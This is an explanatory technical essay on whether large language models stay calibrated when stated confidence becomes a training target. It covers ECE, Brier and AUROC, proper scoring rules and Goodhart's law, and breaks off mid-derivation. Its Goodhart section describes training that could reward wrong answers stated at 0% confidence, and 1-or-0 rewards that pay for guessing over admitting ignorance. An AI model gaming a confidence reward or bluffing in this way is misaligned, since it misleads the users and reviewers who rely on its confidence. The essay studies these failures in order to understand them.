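# Does calibration survive when confidence becomes a training target?

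## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. A large language model's confidence is the probability it gives, in any form, that its answer is correct. Researchers hold these models to the same standard, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. A company can use confidence to decide which answers to send to a human reviewer and which to let through, but only if the low-confidence answers are in fact more likely to be wrong.

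For a long time, researchers mostly measured a model's confidence after training was finished. More recently, they have begun to train on it, rewarding a model for stating an accurate confidence number or, in some cases, simply a high one. A number that was informative before it became a training target may stop being informative afterward, and whether that happens depends a good deal on the details of the training.

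*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The winner was Annick Bricaud, and all three versions answered incorrectly. The base model, with no further training, named Lisa Levin with a confidence of 0.95. The second version, whose training rewarded only correct answers, named Laurence C. Smith with a confidence of 100 out of 100. The third, whose training also scored its stated confidence, named a Dr. David W. Schiedek with a confidence of 0.25.

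All three answers are wrong, and only the third comes with a usable warning. A single question is weak evidence of poor calibration, though, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong on about one in twenty of the answers it gives at 95% confidence. Also, the second version had never learned to state a confidence, so the researchers got the 100 by appending the beginning of a sentence about its confidence and letting the model fill in the number. The question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and results on the full set are stronger evidence. The base model answered 13.5% of them correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 81 percentage points on average.

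### Where the number comes from

There are three common sources of confidence, and they can disagree about the same answer.

The oldest is token probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one, so anyone with access to those probabilities can compute how likely the model was to write a given answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply them up over the tokens of an answer $y$ to a question $q$:

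$$\mathrm{Conf}(y)=\prod_{i}\pi(y_i\mid q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's output distribution. This formula gives longer answers lower scores just because they are longer, so other researchers average over the tokens instead. A deeper problem is that the product gives the probability of a piece of text, not the probability that the text is true. A model may put all its probability on one fact but split it between two spellings of that fact.

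Verbalized confidence requires no access to the model's internals, because the model writes its confidence as a number or phrase next to its answer. Papers elicit it in different ways. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask for a letter from A to D plus a probability from 0 to 100, and tell the model that a pure guess corresponds to 25. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead uses a second step, in which the model sees the question again with its own full response and rates that response from 0 to 100. A hybrid method called P(True) asks the model whether a proposed answer is true or false and uses the token probability of "true" as the confidence.

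Another way to measure confidence is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. If 40 of 50 sampled responses match, the agreement is 0.8. This requires no access to the model's internals and no stated confidence, though the extra samples cost money. But a model can also repeat a wrong answer consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question from OpenAI's now rather old GPT-4.1 family on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in only 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those, although the two models had roughly equal accuracy overall.

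In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) show that a model's verbalized confidence and its token probability can differ widely, and that the gap depends on how the token probability is measured. Using five open models and four question sets, they kept each answer and its verbalized confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which of the two sources looked better calibrated.

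A model's "confidence" can refer to different quantities, such as the number it writes or the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Training one may leave the other largely unchanged, so the meaning of any training result depends on which one the researchers trained and which they measured.

### Three measures and a worked example

Write $c_i$ for the confidence on answer $i$, and $z_i$ for the outcome: 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated when $\Pr(z=1\mid c)=c$ for every value $c$ that the model uses. With a finite number of answers nobody can check this value by value, so the usual practice is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

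$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

It is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination: how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

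$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c_{\text{correct}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\Pr(c_{\text{correct}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every number would not change it.

Now suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, and consider some ways it might attach confidence to them.

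| Confidence on the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on 50 answers (45 correct), 0.5 on the other 50 (25 correct) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 on every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is zero, and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because it is the same for all of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this point in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to explain why they report AUROC next to ECE.

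In the second row the model is just as well calibrated, since 45 of 50 is 90% and 25 of 50 is 50%, but its confidence now helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, and 850 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. In the third row the model is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

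The third row also shows why a falling ECE can mislead during training. Suppose the model still assigns 0.95 confidence to every answer while training raises its accuracy from 70% to 90%. ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.05, although the model has learned nothing about its own uncertainty. Ma and colleagues note that ECE can fall trivially in this way, and add a version restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This version is useful for isolating overconfidence, but in this example it would fall by the same amount.

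ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. For example, a model might assign 0.66 to 50 of the same 100 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 0.74 to the other 50, of which 25 are correct. The less accurate group gets the higher confidence, so AUROC drops to 0.26. With five equal bins, both groups fall between 0.6 and 0.8, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so ECE is zero. With ten bins, the groups separate and ECE is 0.24. Real data are rarely this extreme, but researchers can choose the number of bins, and ECE is also biased when the sample is small.

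Confidence scores can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Damani and colleagues tested the token probability of final answers as a confidence score for a model trained only for correctness. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, this score had a poor ECE of 0.36. They attribute this to the model committing to an answer during its written reasoning, which makes the final answer highly probable. Yet the score ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than any other method they compared on that set, with an AUROC of 0.72.

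*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of verbalized confidence in 11 models on six question sets. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. This nine-point gap averages over errors in both directions. Most models were underconfident on easy sets and overconfident on hard ones, as people tend to be.

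### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the measure most often used as a training reward, so it is worth knowing what goes into it. Group the answers by stated confidence. If a group has confidence $c$ and a fraction $a$ of its answers is correct, its average squared error is $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. The first part is the group's miscalibration and the second is the spread of outcomes within the group. Average over groups with weights $w_g$, and apply the law of total variance to the second part, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) does. With $\bar a$ for overall accuracy, the result is:

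$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(c_g-a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(a_g-\bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The split comes from weather forecasting, where Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1973) worked it out. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended it to strictly proper scores for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes.

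For the 100 answers the irreducible part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in every row. Constant 0.7 adds nothing and subtracts nothing. The 0.9 and 0.5 model subtracts 0.2² = 0.04 for discrimination, which gives 0.17. Constant 0.95 adds 0.25² = 0.0625, which gives about 0.27. (The backwards model also gets its 0.04 for discrimination, since this term only asks whether different confidences go with different accuracies. It pays for the wrong order under calibration error.)

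A method can lower calibration error while making the other terms worse. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a recalibration method for image classifiers that its proposers had evaluated only by calibration error. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, the method cut the calibration term by more than 90%, but it also reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3% and more than doubled the Brier score.

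Reading the Brier score as a measure of calibration is the opposite mistake. *ConfidenceBench* ranks 15 models by Brier score and describes the leaders as the best calibrated. Its most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% of the questions right and scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. The irreducible part of the score is about 0.143 at the model's accuracy and 0.208 at the human's, so the human's confidence judgments lowered the score by roughly 0.10 and the model's by only 0.04. The human's judgments were therefore much more informative about their own errors than the model's were, despite the nearly equal scores. The scores also give little support to the benchmark's finding that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, since Claude Opus 4.6, the model it ranks first, also scored 0.103.

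The term $\bar a(1-\bar a)$ is irreducible only for a fixed set of answers. Training can change the model's answers, and the term is zero when they are all correct or all wrong.

### Reinforcement learning, reward and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model samples a response to a question, a grader gives the response a numerical score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. This method doesn't require examples of good responses.

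In correctness-only training, often called RLVR ("reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards"), the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This reward therefore doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a careful derivation, or "I don't know" from a confident mistake. A calibration reward adds a term that depends on the stated confidence and on whether the answer was correct.

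GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a widely used algorithm for turning rewards into updates. It samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{\sigma}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight responses are correct under a 1-or-0 reward, each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training. In the standard form, all tokens in a response share one advantage, so training raises or lowers the likelihood of the reasoning, the answer and any stated confidence together.

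### Goodhart's law

The worry about training on a measure goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern in data "will tend to collapse" when people start to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. An example of the weak form would be a model that ends up reporting 99% confidence in every answer, and an example of the strong form would be a model whose answers get worse so that its confidence can look better.

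*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that "collapse" can happen. The mildest is the regressional variant. If the measure equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high measure also selects for noise that happened to raise it, so the goal falls short of the measure. For example, if we sample twenty answers to a question and keep the one with the highest stated confidence, that confidence will probably be too high, because noise helped raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant seems the easiest to overcome, by using Bayes' rule to discount for the noise. Calibrated confidence already includes this discount, so answers given at 90% are right nine times in ten despite the noise. But this is guaranteed only for the pool of answers on which calibration was checked, and keeping only the most confident of twenty answers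 creates a different pool.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimization moves into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. For confidence, that region might be a kind of question that training never covered, or a range of confidence that the model rarely used before. The relation does vary by region. Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess would fall within a given number of years, then compared that with the true probability from US life tables. When the margin was one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%, while with wide margins the models tended to be underconfident. The experiment did not train models on confidence, so it does not demonstrate a Goodhart effect, but it does suggest that good calibration at one level of difficulty is weak evidence of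 good calibration at another.

Causal Goodhart effects arise when someone intervenes on a measure in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case, a teacher changes students' grades, which doesn't affect what the students have learned. Verbalized confidence seems especially vulnerable to this because it is a few tokens at the end of a response, and training can raise or lower the stated number without changing whatever makes the answer right or wrong.

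The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a probably apocryphal story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A calibration score can be exploited in a similar way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. This matters even if the model isn't scheming. If training rewards only low calibration error, wrong answers with 0% confidence are among the most highly rewarded responses, and an algorithm that makes highly rewarded responses more likely may find them.

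All four variants require a gap between the measure and the goal. The gap is very large when training rewards only high confidence. It is much narrower when a proper scoring rule compares the stated confidence with the outcome, because reporting the true probability then gives the highest expected reward on the training questions.

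## Why a proper scoring rule makes honest confidence the best report

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. Roth (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Forecasting with Proper Scoring Rules*, introduces the idea with a gambler who follows politics but will reveal his opinions only through bets. If we pay him $1 for naming the winner of an election, he will name the likelier candidate, but we can't tell whether he puts that candidate's chances at 51% or 99%. We could instead ask for the probability $c$ that candidate A wins, and pay him $c$ dollars if A wins and $1-c$ dollars if A loses. If he believes the chance is 70%, he expects $0.7c+0.3(1-c)=0.3+0.4c$ dollars, which rises with $c$, so he should announce 100% even though the payment seems to reward accuracy.

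*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Paying $1 for the right name is proper but not strictly proper, because a gambler who believes 51% expects the same payment whether he announces 51% or 99%. Paying $c$ dollars is not proper.

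The gambler's "true probability" is the one he believes, but training a model requires no assumption about beliefs. The loss is an average over actual outcomes, so the single confidence that minimizes it for a group of answers is the fraction of them that are correct.

### Squared, logarithmic and absolute error

Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is correct and $c$ the stated confidence. The expected Brier score splits just as it did for a group of answers with the same confidence:

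$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when $c=p$. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

The log score charges $-\ln c$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Its expected value and the derivative with respect to $c$ are

$$L(c)=-p\ln c-(1-p)\ln(1-c),\qquad L'(c)=-\frac{p}{c}+\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

The derivative is negative when $c$ is below $p$, zero at $c=p$ and positive above it, so the log score is strictly proper too.

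Absolute error charges $1-c$ for a correct answer and $c$ for a wrong one. The expected loss is $p(1-c)+(1-p)c=p+(1-2p)c$, which is a straight line in $c$ and so has its minimum at one end. The best report is 1 whenever $p$ is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. This is the gambler's second bet again, written as a loss. Here are the expected losses for an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct:

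| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.304 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | infinite | 0.300 |

Absolute error would be harmless if we could measure it against $p$, but we only observe whether the answer was right. Roth gives this as an important reason why regression models minimize squared rather than absolute error.

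There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they all have the same geometry. Fix a report $c$ and plot its expected score, with higher now meaning better, against the true probability $p$. The result is a straight line, because $p$ only sets the weights on the two outcomes. Under a proper rule, this line touches the curve of best achievable scores at $p=c$ and never rises above it. A curve with that property is convex. Conversely, any convex curve $G$ yields a proper rule if we pay out the heights of its tangent lines:

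$$S(c,1)=G(c)+(1-c)\,G'(c),\qquad S(c,0)=G(c)-c\,G'(c)$$

The rule is strictly proper if the curve $G$ has no straight stretches. Setting $G(c)=-c(1-c)$ gives a score of $-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterized the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Savage's 1971 paper made proper rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's formula rigorous.

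All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but they penalize departures from it differently. Stating 0.99 when the true probability is 0.90 adds 0.008 to the expected loss under the Brier score, and so does stating 0.59 when it is 0.50. Under the log score, the same two errors add 0.144 and 0.016. A proper score can be seen as a weighted average of the losses from many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to send an answer to a human reviewer, each with its own threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts much more weight on those near 0 and 1. When training falls short of the optimum, the choice of rule therefore affects which errors remain.

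### When the confidence is a piece of text

The derivations above treat confidence as a number that training can adjust smoothly. Verbalized confidence is a token, and the model has a probability distribution over which token to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapt the Brier score to this case. If $q_i$ is the probability of writing confidence level $i$ out of $N$, and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their loss is

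$$\ell(q,z)=\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(z-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

By the same algebra as before, each level contributes $q_i\left[(i/N-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]$ to the expected loss. The loss is lowest when all the probability is on the level closest to $p$. With $p=0.7$, always writing 70% has an expected loss of 0.21, while writing 60% half the time and 80% the other half has an expected loss of 0.22, even though those reports also average 70%.

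The theorem shows where the loss is lowest, but not how close training will get to that minimum. Li and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with this loss on HotpotQA and tested them on other questions from the same dataset. Expected calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen. The theorem applies equally to all three models, so something else must explain Qwen's remaining error.

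### Pretraining already has probabilities as its target

A language model's probabilities are already a training target during pretraining, before anyone rewards it for stating a confidence. The model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the log score, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible outcome instead of just "correct" and "wrong".

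Base models, which have had only this training, typically have well-calibrated next-token probabilities. When the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence in the answer is often calibrated too. So, despite Goodhart's law, a probability can be calibrated even when training optimizes it. Calibration depends more on which score the training uses.

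Pretraining is an unusually favourable case, though, because the model cannot change which token came next, so it can only lower its loss by predicting better. A model scored on its confidence in its own answers can also change the answers, which makes it harder to choose a reward.

The argument so far also has a gap. The true probabilities give the lowest possible loss, but no real model reaches it, and a model that is still far from it could, in principle, be badly calibrated.

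### Calibration without reaching the optimum

Even perfectly minimizing a proper loss does not always produce calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Half the cases have label 0 and a value $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half have label 1 and $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 when $x$ is below −1, one half when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1.

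The S-curve with the lowest log loss gives a probability of about 0.8 near $x=1$, where the true probability jumps from 0.5 to 1. This best fit is miscalibrated because logistic regression can shift and stretch its curve but cannot put steps in it. The model could have given 0.5 everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

Suppose a model's answers at 70% confidence are correct only 60% of the time. Replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 would lower the Brier score on those answers by 0.01. If 70% of them were correct, replacing 0.7 with another number would not help, because the Brier score is proper. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss. This condition is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss, since a model that gives 0.7 to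 every question satisfies it if it is right 70% of the time.

Real models are at best approximately calibrated, and a neural network can't easily apply an arbitrarily jagged function to its outputs. The more useful version of the result therefore considers only gentle adjustments. An adjustment $\kappa$ replaces $c$ with $c+\eta(c)$, where $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the corrections to two confidences can't differ by more than the confidences themselves do. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in Brier score available from such an adjustment:

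$$\mathrm{pGap}=\mathbb{E}\big[(z-c)^2\big]-\inf_{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\kappa(c))^2\big]$$

They compare it with the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins. It is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[(z-c)\,\eta(c)]$ over all 1-Lipschitz functions $\eta$ with values between −1 and 1. The two quantities bound each other:

$$\mathrm{smCE}^2\;\le\;\mathrm{pGap}\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{smCE}$$

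Adding a correction $\eta$ changes the expected squared error by $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(z-c)\eta]+\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$, and both bounds follow from this. The first term can lower the loss by at most twice the smooth calibration error and the second can't lower it, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, any allowed $\eta$ with $\beta=\mathbb{E}[(z-c)\eta]$ can be scaled down to the correction $\beta\eta$. The first term then lowers the loss by $2\beta^2$ and the second raises it by at most $\beta^2$, so the gap is at least $\beta^2$.

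A model that outputs 0.8 confidence on every question and is right 70% of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a post-processing gap of 0.01. Because the lower bound squares the calibration error, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires knowing that no gentle adjustment would improve the Brier score by more than 0.0025. Training could easily miss a gain that small.

A similar theorem holds for the log score if the adjustment acts on the log-odds $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which a network computes just before converting them to a probability.

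A large network could have a small post-processing gap when logistic regression doesn't because it can compute a gentle adjustment of its own output with a few extra layers. If such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss on new data, further training or a slightly deeper network should find it. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized procedure that minimizes squared loss plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of complexity. If the class of models includes every gentle adjustment of its members, and an adjustment adds at most one unit of complexity, the resulting model has a post-processing gap of at most $\lambda$, and so a calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. They also conjecture that ordinary gradient descent would find such easy improvements, but they call this speculative and have no proof that training a real network produces calibration.

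### From tokens to meanings

Calibrated next-token probabilities don't obviously give calibrated confidence in an answer of several words, because a model can split its probability among wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) address this by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping them by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often that group's answer is correct.

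Semantic calibration is a surprising result of pretraining, which does not group answers by meaning. The proposed explanation builds on the argument about easy gains. Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a set of questions but answers only 60% of them correctly. It could lower its log loss by shifting probability away from every phrasing of the answer it gives most often to each question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes any of these adjustments that are easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible, but they can prove only weaker versions of it.

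The adjustment is easy when the model can estimate how likely it is to give a particular answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities of the first token. To change them by the right amount, it needs an internal estimate, before writing anything, of how likely it is to end up at a "Paris" answer. It does not need to know whether Paris is correct. The paper proves that, given such estimates at each step, a small circuit added to the model can make the adjustment.

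The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Models that have gone through reinforcement learning or preference training may not be, because those methods don't minimize a proper loss. Chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, should break calibration on hard problems, because the model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

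They tested this in over 650 evaluations, using Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

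Instruction-tuned models differ from base models in many ways, so a comparison within one family is more informative. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was well calibrated after pretraining and remained fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, which uses the log score on example responses. It became significantly miscalibrated after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from only one family. The theory also helps explain Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly, since that model had much more training after pretraining.

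Chain-of-thought broke base models' calibration on the maths problems by making them underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often won by a small margin. The underconfidence arises partly because the experiment measures the accuracy of the most common answer rather than that of a single response. If the most common answer is right and 60% of the samples give it, then 60% is too low as the confidence in the majority vote, but it is exactly the chance that a single sampled response is correct, so it would not mislead someone who reads only one response.

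The most direct test of the mechanism used LoRA adapters (small add-on modules) trained to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration error was higher where the adapters predicted poorly. But the test covered only 15 combinations of model size and response style on GSM8K, and all but one of the poorly predicted cases used chain-of-thought. If chain-of-thought harms calibration in some other way, the results would look much the same.

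These results also don't extend to confidence that a model writes down. On SimpleQA, base models were well calibrated by the sampling measure, but Damani and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B stated confidence far above its accuracy on the same set. Pretraining scores the probabilities a model assigns to answers, but does little to train it to write a percentage that matches them.

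### What the guarantee assumes

The statement that honest confidence is the best report depends on several conditions, and each of them can fail in practice.

- The outcome labels are correct. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, but the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten. The best report is then 72%, and the model learns to predict the grader instead of the truth.

- There is enough data for the training loss to track the loss on new questions. A model that memorizes its training questions can report 0 or 1 on each of them with no loss at all. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier generation of image classifiers was overconfident: researchers trained them to fit small datasets completely. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language model developers usually stop training before the loss on held-out data rises, while developers of classifiers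 often watched only the error rate and kept going.

- The optimizer gets close to the optimum, or at least finds the easy gains, and it pursues the score as written. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant is safe, but other rescalings may not be. Weather forecasters often report skill scores, which divide a forecast's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible on the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. GRPO also divides rewards by a quantity that depends on the outcomes, so it needs a separate check.

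- Nothing else of value depends on the report. If a confident tone also earns approval from users or from a second reward, the best report is no longer the true probability.

- The test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Imagine a model that reports 70% on every question, when half of the questions are easy and it gets 90% of those right, and the other half are hard and it gets 50% right. It is perfectly calibrated on the mixture and overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions alone. A model that reported the true probability for each question would survive this change, but the results on post-processing guarantee only calibration on average. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their own finding to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the popular answer in the training text is often the wrong one.

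## What happens to confidence when training rewards only correct or preferred answers

Pretraining scores a model's probabilities with a proper scoring rule, but much of the later training does not. Correctness-only training rewards right answers regardless of the model's confidence, and preference training rewards responses that people like. Neither reward depends on whether the model's confidence was accurate, but both can change that confidence, and they can affect token probabilities and verbalized confidence differently.

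### Why a 1-or-0 reward pays for guessing

Suppose a model is rewarded 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and has a 10% chance of getting someone's birthday right. A guess scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing never scores less than abstaining, however small the chance of being right, so training favours guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare the model to a student facing a difficult exam question.

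Their argument is mainly about benchmarks. Developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark scores, so a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" can push models toward guessing even if nobody trains on it directly. The vast majority of the popular benchmarks they surveyed give no credit for it.

They also ran four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. They report each model's accuracy and net score (correct minus wrong answers). The other two columns are calculated from those figures by subtraction and are accurate to within a point or so.

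| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4. That comparison wasn't controlled, but a second experiment compared each model with itself. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

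Kalai and colleagues prove, in a stylized setting, that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least roughly 20% of them. "Calibrated" here means only that the model produces its high-probability texts about as often as the training data contain them. A model has to give up some of this calibration to learn to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday, so not every departure from the pretrained probabilities is a fault. Departures are worrying when they make confidence less accurate for the answers a model does give.

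Guessing does not have to make a model miscalibrated. When training rewards only correct answers, a model that guesses a birthday could add that it is only 10% sure and earn the same reward as if it had stated the guess alone.

### Why certainty earns the most

The reward does put pressure on token probabilities, though. Imagine ten questions that look alike to the model, where the right answer is A for six of them and B for the other four. The log score is best when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. A model that samples its answers with these probabilities is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always answered A, it would be right 60% of the time. With probability $\pi$ on A, the expected reward is

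$$0.6\,\pi+0.4\,(1-\pi)=0.4+0.2\,\pi$$

This is a straight line in $\pi$, like the expected payment in the gambler's second bet, so the best choice is $\pi=1$. The model then answers A with 100% probability and is right 60% of the time. Correctness-only training has raised accuracy by eight points, but the token probability is no longer calibrated.

Ma and colleagues make a related argument about a single question. The expected reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses:

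$$J=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)$$

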